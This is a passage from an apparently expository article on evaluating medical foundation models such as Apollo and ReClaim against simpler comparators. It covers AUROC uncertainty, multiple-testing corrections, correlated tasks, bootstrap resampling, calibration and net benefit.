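A gap this large could reflect a real benefit of pretraining. A network with many parameters needs many labelled patients, and a cancer task may have only a few hundred. The larger gains in NWICU also suggest that pretraining matters more when data are scarce. But the comparator's AUROC of 0.626 could also mean that the developers trained it badly, for example by stopping too late or by using a network too large for the number of patients, and we can't determine from the AUROC which explanation is right.

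Boosted trees on code counts would help to settle whether the labelled data could support a better model than the network that scored 0.626, because they usually need less data and less care to train. If they reached 0.70 with the same labelled patients, the answer would clearly be yes, and Apollo's lead over the best conventional method would be 3.5 points instead of 10.9. If the trees also scored about 0.63, the case for pretraining would be much stronger. It would also be useful to compare the network with a model that uses only age and sex, since a network that does worse than that is almost certainly faulty. The size of ReClaim's lead may also depend on a fault in its LightGBM comparator, which fell to chance on later years.

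Developers can also report how thoroughly they tuned each model. *TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 models on 94 biomedical tables. It tested nearly every model with the default settings and up to 100 others, with the same time limits for all. Tuning and refitting took 95% of the 5,334 hours of computing. Few teams will use that much computing on models they hope to beat, but they can at least state how many settings they tried for their own model and for each comparator.

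The last comparator in the list, another foundation model, can be the easiest to beat. BEHRT, which is pretrained on patient records, had a mean AUROC of 0.59 over Pollet and McDermott's 40 tasks. The small trees, which took 11 seconds per task, had 0.80. A new model could score 0.15 higher than their version of BEHRT and still do worse than the trees. Beating another foundation model is informative only if that model has beaten a strong simple model on the same tasks.

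### Reuse, few labels and rare diseases

Developers of foundation models can reply that one model for hundreds of tasks is worth having even if specialised models are slightly better at each task. Moritz Gerstung, one of Delphi's developers, points out in Scientific American's *New AI Tool Predicts Which of 1,000 Diseases Someone May Develop* that a clinician would otherwise have to run dozens of tools to get a full answer. A hospital would also have to maintain them all.

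Pollet and McDermott's timings support the argument about computing time, but only for some ways of using a foundation model. Once MOTOR is pretrained, fitting a linear probe for another task takes about 43 minutes, nearly all of it spent computing the patients' representations. Training the wide trees for another task takes 17.3 hours. For 261 tasks, the number in Apollo, that would be about 8 days of computing compared with 188. Fine-tuning MOTOR is the slowest option, however, at 64 hours per task. The methods may have run on different hardware, but the gaps are too large for that to matter much.

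The probe takes less compute than the wide trees, but it is also less accurate. Its mean AUROC was only one point lower on the eight timed tasks and 5.6 points lower over all 40. Its 40-task mean of 0.81 was barely above that of the small trees, which could handle 261 tasks in under an hour once someone had chosen the measurements.

One argument for pretrained models is that they already represent which diseases and drugs go together, so they should need fewer labeled examples of each outcome. Earlier tests on EHRSHOT found this advantage for CLMBR. In *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning*, Demirel, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested for it again on all 15 EHRSHOT tasks, after reducing the size of some. They trained every method first on ten patients with the outcome and ten without, then on larger groups.

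| Method | Mean AUROC, 10 patients per group | Mean AUROC, all labelled patients |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees on code counts | About 0.60 | Below 0.725 |
| CLMBR with a linear probe | About 0.60 | 0.725 |
| Fixed template filled in by a language model | 0.649 | 0.763 |
| Free summary by a language model | 0.701 | 0.772 |

CLMBR's developers had pretrained it on 2.57 million patients from the same source, but it had no clear advantage with 20 labelled patients, where by this argument its advantage should have been largest. It beat the count-based trees when all labels were available. That result also conflicts with Gao and colleagues' result, probably because the two teams used different tasks, labels and count features.

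The methods that did help with few labels use a general language model. For the template, the language model reads 40 varied patient records and lists what to extract for the task, such as recent chest pain or kidney function when predicting a heart attack. For the summary, it describes each patient's risk factors and weighs them. A second model then turns the text into numbers for a linear probe. When Demirel and colleagues removed the weighing from the summaries, the AUROC fell noticeably with few labels but hardly at all with many. So prior medical knowledge seems to make up for missing labels, but here that knowledge came from general text rather than millions of patient records.

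ReClaim's lead over LightGBM was larger for rare diseases, but in *FoMoH* conventional models often did better on them. Both results could be right, because ReClaim is fine-tuned and the *FoMoH* models relied on probes, which have very few cases to learn from when a disease is rare.

TabBioMed tests a related idea on tables with one row per patient or sample. Its foundation models are pretrained on other tables, many of them artificial, and then applied to the new one. At least one of them was among the five best models on 88 of the 94 datasets, compared with 57 for tree-based models. That sounds decisive, but five of the 21 models in the main comparison were foundation models, so one would appear in the top five on about 74 datasets by luck alone. The ten models with the best average ranks, which include the boosted-tree models CatBoost and LightGBM, did not differ significantly from one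 another. (Four members of the team also helped develop iLTM, one of the foundation models in the top ten.)

The foundation models had the highest estimated rating on classification tasks with both small and large datasets. But they were much slower to use, with the one that had the best average rank taking 24 seconds per thousand rows, compared with 0.02 seconds for LightGBM. The foundation models' advantage looks clearer with very few rows. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports the November 2026 leaderboard of TabBench-Bio, a separate benchmark that allows at most 100 training rows. The leading foundation model is rated 240 points above a random forest, so it should win about 80% of comparisons between the two. That forest uses default settings, so the gap to a tuned one may be smaller.

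Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues left out tasks that depend on the order of events over time, so their results don't show whether Apollo or ReClaim would beat boosted trees. However, they show that the choice between a foundation model and a count-based model is partly a false one. TabPFN, a foundation model that was among the best in TabBioMed, is also one of the two models that Gao and colleagues ran on their 776 counts. A hospital can use a foundation model to make predictions from a table of counts without pretraining anything on its own records.

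## Computing uncertainty for one task and for the whole suite

Apollo's AUROC for aortic stenosis is only 1.5 points higher than that of age and sex. Whether such a lead could be due to chance depends on how much the AUROC would change if the model were tested on different patients. For a single task, that change depends mostly on how many test patients had the outcome. For a whole suite, it also depends on how closely the tasks are related.

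### From 1.4 million patients to 50 events

A task on harm from one drug uses only a small part of a large held-out set. Here is an invented task for a test set as large as the one Zhang and colleagues used:

| Step | Share kept | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out patients | | 1,400,000 |
| Took the drug | 0.2% | 2,800 |
| Eligible for the task | 60% | 1,680 |
| Harmed within the horizon | 3% | 50 |

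This leaves 50 events and 1,630 non-events. Suppose the model has an AUROC of 0.80. The standard error is the typical distance between this measured value and the one we would get with an unlimited number of similar patients. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for it:

SE = √( [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁ × n₀) )

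Here A is the AUROC, n₁ is the number of patients with the outcome and n₀ is the number without it. Q₁ is the probability that two random patients with the outcome both score higher than one random patient without it. Q₂ is the probability that one random patient with the outcome scores higher than two random patients without it. The formula needs Q₁ and Q₂ because an AUROC compares every patient with the outcome to every patient without it, and these pairs aren't independent. If one patient with the outcome has an unusually low score, hundreds of pairs are in the wrong order.

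Q₁ and Q₂ can be counted from the scores or approximated as Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A). In Hanley and McNeil's example, one reader rated 109 brain scans, 51 of them abnormal, on a five-point scale. The AUROC was 0.893, and both methods give a standard error of 0.032.

For the drug task, Q₁ is 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711, so

SE = √( [0.16 + 49 × 0.0267 + 1,629 × 0.0711] / (50 × 1,630) ) = 0.038

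A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 0.73 to 0.87. The model could be mediocre or very good.

On its two amiodarone tasks, Apollo had an AUROC of 0.673 for an overactive thyroid and 0.638 for an underactive one. If each task had 50 events and 1,630 non-events, the standard error of this 0.035 difference would be about 0.06, so we couldn't say which condition Apollo predicts better.

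Nearly all of the uncertainty in the drug task comes from the 50 events. If we kept only 163 of the 1,630 non-events, the standard error would rise only from 0.038 to 0.040. We would need about 200 events to halve the standard error. Developers who divide the held-out patients again to train their probes therefore get much less precise estimates for rare harms. If they used 70% of the patients for training, 15 events would be left for testing, and the interval would run from 0.66 to 0.94.

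### How many events are enough

Many developers drop tasks with too few events. Pollet and McDermott based their minimums on a rough bound:

SE ≤ 1 / (2√N)

where N is the size of the smaller group, usually the events. The bound treats each patient in that group as one coin flip, which has a variance of at most ¼. They required at least 150 patients in the smaller group for random tasks, which gives 0.041, and 40 for clinical tasks, which gives 0.079. They describe the bound as a rule for selecting tasks and not as an exact measure of error.

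For the drug task, the bound is 0.071, almost twice the 0.038 from the full formula. The bound is larger mainly because the AUROC calculation compares each harmed patient with 1,630 others, which gives much more information than one coin flip. The next table applies both methods to several event counts, assuming an AUROC of 0.80 and plenty of non-events.

| Events | Where the number comes from | Rough bound | Full formula | 95% interval |
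|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Minimum for ReClaim's rare diseases | 0.151 | 0.080 | 0.64–0.96 |
| 40 | Minimum for Pollet and McDermott's clinical tasks | 0.079 | 0.042 | 0.72–0.88 |
| 50 | The invented drug task | 0.071 | 0.038 | 0.73–0.87 |
| 150 | Minimum for their random tasks | 0.041 | 0.022 | 0.76–0.84 |
| 400 | A typical requirement for checking calibration | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0.77–0.83 |

Ma and colleagues included a disease in their rare-disease comparison if more than 10 people in the test set had it. An AUROC estimated from only 11 cases is very imprecise. The true uncertainty is probably a little larger than the table shows, because ReClaim's test gives small age and sex groups as much weight as large ones. If eight of the 11 cases are in one group and three in another, the standard error rises from 0.080 to 0.090.

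Small counts also distort lists of the best-predicted diseases. A disease with 11 cases and a true AUROC of 0.75 has about a 28% chance of a measured AUROC above 0.80. Ma and colleagues report that 20% of 1,141 diseases had AUROCs above 0.80 and that results varied more among rare diseases. Some rare diseases will therefore rank at the top or bottom of such a list by luck.

This is a limited problem in the claims data, where a test set of a million people contains at least 100 cases of most diseases. It is more serious in the outside tests. Ma and colleagues give prevalence figures for the 1,013 diseases found in all their datasets, and these imply that 133 have only one or two patients in the Stanford data and another 130 have three to five. With a single case and a true AUROC of 0.75, the standard error of the estimated AUROC is about 0.28. At Yale, 96 of the 1,013 diseases have 11 patients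 or fewer.

Guidance for validating a single clinical model recommends far more events than most suites require. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, mention a common rule of thumb of at least 100 events and 100 non-events, or 200 of each to draw a calibration curve. They consider such rules only a starting point, because precision also depends on the model and the patients. They recommend choosing a target width for each confidence interval and calculating the sample size from that width, the expected AUROC, the share of patients with the outcome and the spread of predicted risks.

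*Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* uses as an example a model that predicts which adults in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate, with an expected AUROC of 0.77. In this example, an AUROC interval 0.1 wide requires 149 events. Checking the calibration slope, which measures whether predicted risks are too extreme or too moderate, requires 408. In the drug task, an AUROC interval of the same width would require about 110 events, or 3,700 eligible patients.

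*Predicting hypotension, syncope, and fracture risk in patients indicated for antihypertensive treatment* presents models that predict harms in people who might take blood pressure drugs. The developers calculated that they needed a similar number of events, at least 400, to validate the calibration slope of their model for fainting. A task with 50 events can give a rough idea of how well a model ranks patients, but it can't establish that the predicted risks are right. Riley and colleagues simulated 100 small studies of a perfectly calibrated model, each with about 43 events. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from about 0% to 30%.

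### Several predictions for one patient

These calculations assume that each event comes from a different person. Suppose the drug task instead makes a prediction at each of five clinic visits, so that the 50 harmed patients contribute 250 events. The formula now gives a standard error of 0.017, less than half the earlier value, although the task has no new patients.

The five predictions for one person are usually similar, because most of the record is the same. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the 250 events are worth

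250 / (1 + 4 × 0.8) = 60

independent events, and the standard error is about 0.035. Developers can avoid the problem by using one prediction per patient. If they want to keep all the visits, they can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole patients, as described below.

### Comparing two models on the same patients

Suppose a rival model has an AUROC of 0.75 on the drug task, with a standard error of 0.040. If the two models had been tested on separate groups of patients, the standard error of the 5-point lead would be

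√(0.038² + 0.040²) = 0.055

But both models were tested on the same people. A harmed patient with an unremarkable record probably gets a low score from both, so their errors tend to go in the same direction and partly cancel out when we subtract. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) shows how to take this into account. With a correlation of r between the two AUROCs, the standard error of the difference is

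SE of difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

If r is 0.6, the standard error of the lead is 0.035. The 95% interval for a 5-point lead then runs from about −2 to +12 points, so the rival could be the better model. Excluding zero would require about 95 events.

For the same reason, two models' separate intervals can overlap considerably even when the difference between the models is clear, so it is a mistake to compare the models by checking for overlap.

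### Three ways to sum up a suite

Developers usually combine the results of a suite into a mean AUROC, a share of tasks won or a number of significant results. These summaries can give very different impressions. At Yale New Haven Health, ReClaim beat LightGBM by 5.88 points in mean AUROC but won on only 59.3% of the 1,149 diseases.

This is possible because ReClaim's wins were larger than its losses. If it lost by an average of 6 points where it lost, it must have won by an average of 14 points where it won:

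0.593 × 14.0 − 0.407 × 6 = 5.9

Ma and colleagues seem to have computed the published interval for the mean lead, 4.99 to 6.76 points, by resampling diseases. If so, the leads on individual diseases have a standard deviation of about 15 points. If those leads were normally distributed around the mean of 5.88 points, ReClaim would have won on 65% of diseases. The actual share is lower, so a minority of very large leads must be raising the mean, and ReClaim's lead on a typical disease is smaller than 5.88 points.

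The comparison with Delphi at Yale shows the opposite pattern. ReClaim's mean lead was only 2.02 points, but it won more often than against LightGBM, on 62.9% of diseases. The means alone suggest that Delphi was the much stronger rival, while the win shares suggest that LightGBM was slightly harder to beat. A hospital interested in one disease would want to know the mean lead, the median lead and the win share.

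Another weakness of a win share is that it depends on the size of the test set. Suppose one model is truly 2 points better than another on every disease. If the standard error of each difference is 1 point, the better model will win on about 98% of diseases. If a smaller test set raises the standard error to 8 points, it will win on only 60%, because the error is much larger than the true difference. ReClaim's share of wins over LightGBM fell from 79.9% in the claims data to 59.3% at Yale, which has about a ninth as many test patients. Some of that fall probably reflects noisier measurements rather than a weaker model.

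The mean is less sensitive to this kind of noise because errors in both directions tend to cancel out, but it gives every task the same weight, regardless of how many events the task has. In Pollet and McDermott's clinical tasks for MIMIC-IV, the smaller outcome group has 45 patients for circulatory failure and 11,283 for readmission, yet each task makes up a tenth of the mean.

The number of significant results depends even more on sample size. The 5-point lead in the drug task isn't significant with 50 events, but a half-point lead would be with 10,000 events and the same correlation between the models. A suite on common diseases can therefore produce many significant but trivial improvements, while large improvements on rare harms go unnoticed. A nonsignificant result also doesn't show that two models are equally good.

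### Counting significant results

Apollo reportedly did significantly better than its comparator on 74 of the 95 onset tasks, at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two models were equally good. With 95 tests, some p-values will fall below the threshold by chance.

If Apollo were no better on any of the 95 tasks, we would expect about five significant results (95 × 0.05), so luck can't plausibly explain 74. We can estimate the number of false positives more closely from the 21 tasks that weren't significant. About 95% of the tasks without a real difference should be in this group, so there can be only about 21 / 0.95 = 22 such tasks. That leaves roughly one false positive among the 74.

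We can't tell from this estimate which of the 74 results is false. A claim about a particular disease needs a correction for multiple testing, and there are two common choices.

Holm's method limits the probability of making even one false claim to 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 / 95, the next with 0.05 / 94 and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold. The 5% limit holds no matter how the tasks are related.

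The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of claims that are false. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k × 0.05 / 95, then accepts the claims with the k smallest p-values.

Here is how the two methods work on five invented tasks:

| Task | p-value | Holm's limit | Accepted | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Accepted |
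|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gout | 0.001 | 0.010 | Yes | 0.010 | Yes |
| Asthma | 0.012 | 0.0125 | Yes | 0.020 | Yes |
| Lupus | 0.021 | 0.0167 | No | 0.030 | Yes |
| Stroke | 0.035 | 0.025 | No | 0.040 | Yes |
| Migraine | 0.200 | 0.050 | No | 0.050 | No |

For all 74 of Apollo's results to remain significant under Holm's method, the largest of their p-values would have to be at most 0.05 / 22, or 0.0023. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, 0.039 would be enough. We can't apply either method without the individual p-values, but Benjamini–Hochberg would probably remove few results, while Holm's method could remove many.

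Controlling the false discovery rate suits a developer who wants a list of promising diseases for further study and can accept a few mistakes. Holm's method is better when each claim could lead a clinic to adopt the model. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg method works for independent tests and for many kinds of positively related tests. A stricter version works for tests related in any way, and it divides each limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/95, which is about 5.1.

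Related tasks also make false positives come in clusters. If 30 of the 95 tasks concerned heart disease and the test set happened to contain heart patients whose outcomes Apollo predicted unusually well, many of the 30 could be falsely significant together. The expected number of false positives would be the same as for independent tasks, but the actual number could be much further from the expected number.

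### Why 100 tasks can be worth three

Suites reuse the same test patients for many tasks, and one person often has several related diseases. Many patients with a code for a depressive episode also have one for recurrent depression. If the model happens to do well on these patients, its AUROC will be too high on both tasks. The second result then adds less information than a result on different patients would.

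To see how much this matters for a mean, suppose that a suite has T tasks, that the error in each AUROC has a variance of σ², and that the errors on any two tasks have a correlation of ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are T variances of σ² and T(T − 1) covariances of ρσ², and dividing the sum by T to get the mean divides the variance by T²:

variance of the mean = [Tσ² + T(T − 1)ρσ²] / T² = σ² × [1 + (T − 1)ρ] / T

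The mean of independent tasks would have a variance of σ² divided by their number. The correlated tasks are therefore worth

effective number = T / (1 + (T − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This is the same formula as for repeated visits. With a correlation of 0.3, 10 tasks are worth 10 / 3.7 = 2.7, and 100 tasks are worth 100 / 30.7 = 3.3.

| Tasks | Effective number, correlation 0.3 | Effective number, correlation 0.01 |
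|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 50 |
| 261 (Apollo's prognosis tasks) | 3.3 | 73 |
| 1,208 (ReClaim's diseases) | 3.3 | 92 |

The effective number of tasks can't exceed 1 / ρ, however many the developers add. This limit is 3.3 for a correlation of 0.3 and 100 for a correlation of 0.01. Adding tasks still provides information about more diseases, but beyond some point it hardly makes the mean more certain.

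If each of Apollo's 17 adverse-event tasks had a standard error of 0.038, like the invented drug task, the standard error of their mean would be 0.009 with independent errors and 0.022 with a correlation of 0.3 between errors.

A correlation of 0.3 between every pair of tasks is probably too high if the only source of error is the choice of test patients. In the drug task, the non-events account for only about 1% of the squared standard error. Tasks for two rare diseases that affect different people therefore have almost unrelated errors, even if they share non-events. Suppose 100 tasks form 20 groups of five related diseases, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group and none between groups. The effective number of tasks is then 100 / (1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 45.

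But some errors affect every task at once. All of a suite's results may depend on one training run, one hospital system and one data-preparation program. LightGBM's average AUROC fell to 50% on ReClaim's later data, possibly because of a single mistake in the code counts, which would have damaged the predictions for all 1,131 diseases.

### ReClaim's p-values

Ma and colleagues report a p-value of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶¹ for ReClaim's lead over Delphi in the claims data up to 2022, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test with Holm's correction. The test ranks the 1,208 diseases by the size of the difference in AUROC, ignoring which model won, and adds up the ranks of the diseases on which ReClaim was ahead. If the models were equally good, this sum should be about half the sum of all the ranks.

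To convert the sum into a p-value, the test treats the diseases as 1,208 independent pieces of evidence. A p-value of 10⁻¹⁶¹ corresponds to a result about 27 standard errors from zero. If the leads on different diseases are correlated, the true standard error is larger by a factor of √(1 + 1,207ρ). This gives a rough idea of how the p-value would change:

| Average correlation | Effective number of diseases | Standard errors from zero | Approximate p-value |
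|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,208 | 27.1 | 10⁻¹⁶¹ |
| 0.01 | 92 | 7.5 | 10⁻¹³ |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 2.5 | 0.014 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 0.15 |

Nobody has published the correlation, so we don't know which row is closest to the truth. ReClaim beat Delphi on 92% of diseases, and the last row is not a reason to dismiss that result.

 The table shows only that the published p-value exaggerates how certain the result is.

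Extreme p-values mostly reflect the number of diseases. If a model won on all 20 diseases tested, the smallest possible p-value from this test would be 2 / 2²⁰, about 0.000002. With 1,208 diseases, the exact minimum is around 10⁻³⁶³, but the bell-curve approximation that software normally uses for so many diseases can't go below about 10⁻¹⁹⁸. Ma and colleagues reported a p-value close to that limit, 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁹⁵, when they compared ReClaim before and after fine-tuning and found improvement on 97.9% of diseases.

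A tiny p-value also doesn't protect against a faulty comparison. The p-value for ReClaim's lead over LightGBM on later data is 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁶⁷, even smaller than the one for its lead over Delphi, but LightGBM did no better than guessing on that data. Under its assumptions, the test can rule out chance as the explanation for a lead, but it can't rule out that the competing model was broken.

The win share at Yale has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the 1,149 diseases were independent, the 95% interval around 59.3% would run from 56.5% to 62.1%. With an average correlation of 0.01 between wins, it would run from about 49% to 69%, which includes an even split.

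### Resampling patients across all tasks

Developers don't have to guess the correlation that comes from shared patients. They can measure its effect with a joint bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new test set from the original one:

1. Draw patients at random from the test set until the new set is as large as the original. Put each patient back after the draw, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
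2. Use this same draw for every task and every model. A patient who appears twice counts twice in each task they are eligible for, along with all of their visits.
3. Recompute every AUROC, then the summary of interest, such as the mean lead or the share of tasks won.
4. Repeat this about 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

The models don't need to make new predictions, since each patient's scores stay the same. The second step is important because if developers drew different patients for each task, the errors on related tasks would wrongly cancel out. With 100 tasks and a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, the interval for the mean would be 5.5 times too narrow.

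The method works poorly for very rare outcomes. If only one test patient has a disease, about 37% of the draws omit that patient, and the AUROC can't be computed for those draws. With two such patients, about 14% of draws omit both. This is another reason developers need a minimum number of cases.

### When to resample the tasks too

Whether to resample tasks as well as patients depends on the claim. If developers claim that ReClaim beats Delphi on these 1,208 diseases, they should resample only patients, because the list of diseases is fixed. The choice of tasks adds uncertainty when they claim that a model would also do better on other tasks of the same kind, so in each round they also draw a new list of tasks with replacement and use it for every model.

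Pollet and McDermott resampled both patients and tasks. In each of 2,000 rounds, they drew patients jointly within each dataset and drew ten tasks with replacement for each of their four settings. The resulting intervals show that ten tasks can establish little. Fine-tuning MOTOR instead of using a linear probe raised its mean AUROC by 1.4 points over all 40 tasks (interval 0.7 to 2.2) and by 0.6 points on NWICU's ten clinical tasks alone (interval −0.9 to 2.0). The agreement between the rankings on MIMIC-IV's random tasks and NWICU's clinical tasks was 80% (interval 70% to 92%).

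Resampling tasks makes most sense when the original tasks are a random sample from a known pool, as in the random half of that study. Resampling hand-picked tasks treats the developers' choices as random, so the interval can't account for a tendency to pick tasks that suit the model. If a list already includes nearly every diagnosis category with enough cases, as ReClaim's does, it is hard to say which other diseases the result would apply to.

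Closely related tasks should also stay together. For example, a draw should include either all four of Curiosity's overlapping tasks on haemoglobin A1c or none. Otherwise the bootstrap treats them as four separate pieces of evidence about how the model would do on new tasks.

### Uncertainty that resampling misses

Neither kind of resampling captures the variation between training runs. Training the model again from a different random starting point could slightly change its scores on every task. Pollet and McDermott left this variation out of their intervals because of the compute required. Developers who use linear probes can at least refit the probes several times, which takes little compute.

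The difference between hospitals matters even more. It affects all tasks together, so it doesn't show up in the spread of results within one test set. ReClaim's leads over Delphi illustrate this:

| Test set | Mean lead over Delphi | Published 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out people, up to 2022 | 6.21 points | 5.88–6.56 |
| The same group, from 2023 | 4.93 points | 4.20–5.65 |
| EHRSHOT (Stanford) | 3.61 points | 3.03–4.19 |
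| Yale New Haven Health | 2.02 points | 1.46–2.58 |

The first interval doesn't include any of the other three leads. The four leads have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, about ten times the standard error of 0.17 that the first interval implies. For a hospital estimating how much better ReClaim would be on its own patients, the differences between the rows are therefore more useful than the intervals within them. With only two outside hospital systems, the estimate for a third is very rough, and testing another thousand diseases on the same patients would do little to improve it.

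## Whether good scores would help patients

A hospital can't work out from even a precise AUROC how many patients a model would flag, how many of them would have the disease, or whether finding them would do any good. For that, it needs calibrated risks, a cut-off and a judgement about how bad a false alarm is.

### Calibration slope and intercept

To measure calibration, researchers fit a small model on the test patients:

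ln(odds of the outcome) = a + b × ln(predicted odds)

The odds are the risk divided by one minus the risk, so a risk of 20% means odds of 0.25. The number b is the calibration slope, which is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means the predicted risks are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too moderate.

The calibration intercept is the value of a when researchers fix b at 1. It measures whether predicted risks are too high or too low overall, and its ideal value is 0. With an intercept of −0.69, the true odds are half the predicted odds, so patients with a predicted risk of 20% have a true risk of 11%.

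A model can rank patients well and still give them inaccurate risks. *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2026) presents models that predict which people with mild memory problems will develop Alzheimer's disease. The developers trained them on people who joined a long-running study in 2004–2005 and tested them on people who joined in 2010–2021. The share who developed the disease differed by 32.8 percentage points between the two groups. The models still ranked patients well, as measured by AUROC, but their calibration slope was 2.06. With that slope and an intercept of zero, a predicted risk of 20% would mean a true risk of about 5%, and a predicted 80% would mean about 95%.

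The developers then used half of the later group to correct the risks and the other half to check the result. After Platt scaling, which estimates only a and b, the slope's confidence interval included 1. Isotonic regression, which fits a stepped curve, gave a slope of 0.14 because 205 patients were too few to fit such a flexible curve well. A hospital using all 261 of Apollo's prognosis tasks might need a correction like this for each task, with enough local cases to fit it.

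### Positive predictive value

A doctor usually has to turn a risk into a decision, such as whether to order a scan. If 100 out of 100,000 people will develop a disease, a model with a sensitivity of 80% (the share of future cases it flags) will find 80 of them. If its specificity is 90% (the share of everyone else it doesn't flag), it will also flag 10% of the other 99,900 people, which makes 9,990 false alarms.

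The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who will have the disease. If p is the share of the whole group who will have it, then

PPV = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

The PPV here is 80 / 10,070, or 0.8%. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, this model has an AUROC of 0.93, so its low PPV doesn't come from poor ranking.

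If the disease is more common, the same sensitivity and specificity give a much higher PPV. When 5,000 of the 100,000 people will develop it, the model finds 4,000 of them and raises 9,500 false alarms, so the PPV is about 30%.

### Net benefit

Whether 9,990 false alarms are too many depends on what happens to the people flagged. Net benefit puts cases found and false alarms on one scale:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / number of people

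The threshold t is the risk at which follow-up becomes worthwhile. A doctor who would order a biopsy at a risk of 5% but no lower is willing to accept 19 false alarms for each case found, because 5/95 is 1/19. For a cheap and harmless blood test, the threshold might be 0.5%, or 199 false alarms per case. The table gives the net benefit per 100,000 people. The net benefit is zero if nobody is followed up.

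| Future cases | Follow-up test | Follow up flagged people | Follow up everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Biopsy | −446 | −5,158 |
| 100 | Blood test | 30 | −402 |
| 5,000 | Biopsy | 3,500 | 0 |
| 5,000 | Blood test | 3,952 | 4,523 |

For the rare disease, using the model to choose people for biopsy is worse than doing nothing, but using it to choose people for the blood test is worthwhile. For the common disease, the model is very useful before a biopsy, but if the follow-up is only a blood test, the hospital would do better to test everyone without it.

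The example keeps the same cut-off throughout. In practice, researchers usually flag everyone whose predicted risk exceeds t and repeat the calculation for many values of t, which gives a decision curve. Poor calibration can then lead doctors to flag too many or too few people, but a poorly calibrated model can still be useful. In the Alzheimer's study, using the model gave a higher net benefit than treating everyone or no one at thresholds from 1% to 30%, even before the developers corrected the predicted risks.

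Ranking models by net benefit can also reverse their ranking by AUROC. Suppose another model predicts the common disease with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 70%, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71. Used before a biopsy, this model has a net benefit of 1,500, while the model for the rare disease has a net benefit of −446 despite its AUROC of 0.93. A model would therefore not necessarily be most useful on the tasks with the highest AUROCs in a suite.

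All these figures rest on the assumption that finding a case is a gain. If doctors have nothing useful to offer the people they find, or if treatment helps low-risk patients more, as with the drug in the earlier example, patients might not benefit even when the calculated net benefit is high.

### Differences between groups of patients

Good average calibration can hide large errors. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for each of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 150 of the men and 50 of the women develop the disease. The model predicted 200 cases in total, and 200 occurred. But a doctor who follows up everyone with a predicted risk above 8% would include all the women, whose true risk is only 5%. With a threshold of 12%, the doctor would miss all the men, whose true risk is 15%.

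*FoMoH* covers these questions most directly of the suites discussed so far. Pang and colleagues included calibration and fairness among the measures they think every such evaluation needs, and they considered differences in healthcare use as well as the usual demographic groups. Healthcare use matters because a model can wrongly treat a short record as a sign of good health, as the earlier results for Delphi suggest.

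On other suites, Ma and colleagues report ReClaim's AUROC by age, and Nagarathnam and colleagues report Curiosity's separately for children and adults. These results show in which age groups the models rank patients less accurately, but a clinic would also need each group's calibration and its PPV at the cut-off the clinic plans to use.

Such results are uncommon in related research too. *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence* (2026) reviews 177 studies of medical models that, like Apollo, combine several types of data. Only 41 met the review's standard for calibration, only 33 met its standard for decision utility, and none tested its model prospectively. About 85% of the studies that didn't meet the decision utility standard claimed some value beyond predictive performance. Claims of better care or outcomes were rarer in this group (6.5%) than among the studies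 that met the standard (32.2%).

### Cancer prediction compared with existing screening criteria

A model with a low PPV may still be better than the rule doctors use now. *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (Park, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested this for eight cancers. It used data from All of Us, a US research programme that combines health records, genetic data and surveys from volunteers. After exclusions, the study had about 38,000 people with cancer and 211,279 controls.

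For each cancer, they trained boosted trees on the diagnoses recorded up to a year before the cancer diagnosis. They then flagged the same share of people with the model as with an existing criterion, such as age or an inherited mutation, and compared the lift. Lift is the share of flagged people who have the cancer, divided by the share in the whole group. It also equals sensitivity divided by the share of people flagged, so we can calculate roughly how many of the cancers each method finds:

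| Cancer | Existing criterion | People flagged | Lift, criterion | Lift, model | Cancers found, criterion | Cancers found, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | Age 40–74 | 64% | 1.32 | 1.44 | 84% | 92% |
| Colorectal | Age 45 or over | 64% | 1.39 | 1.38 | 89% | 88% |
| Lung | Smoking history and age 50–80 | 23% | 2.59 | 2.89 | 60% | 66% |
| Prostate | Age 55–69 | 30% | 1.84 | 2.95 | 55% | 89% |
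| Liver | Hepatitis B or C, or cirrhosis | 3% | 15.9 | 22.2 | 48% | 67% |
| Pancreas | Inherited mutation | 1% | 4.71 | 15.3 | 5% | 15% |
| Ovarian | BRCA mutation | 0.4% | 8.82 | 25.1 | 4% | 10% |
| Stomach | Family history of stomach cancer | 1% | 6.64 | 4.43 | 7% | 4% |

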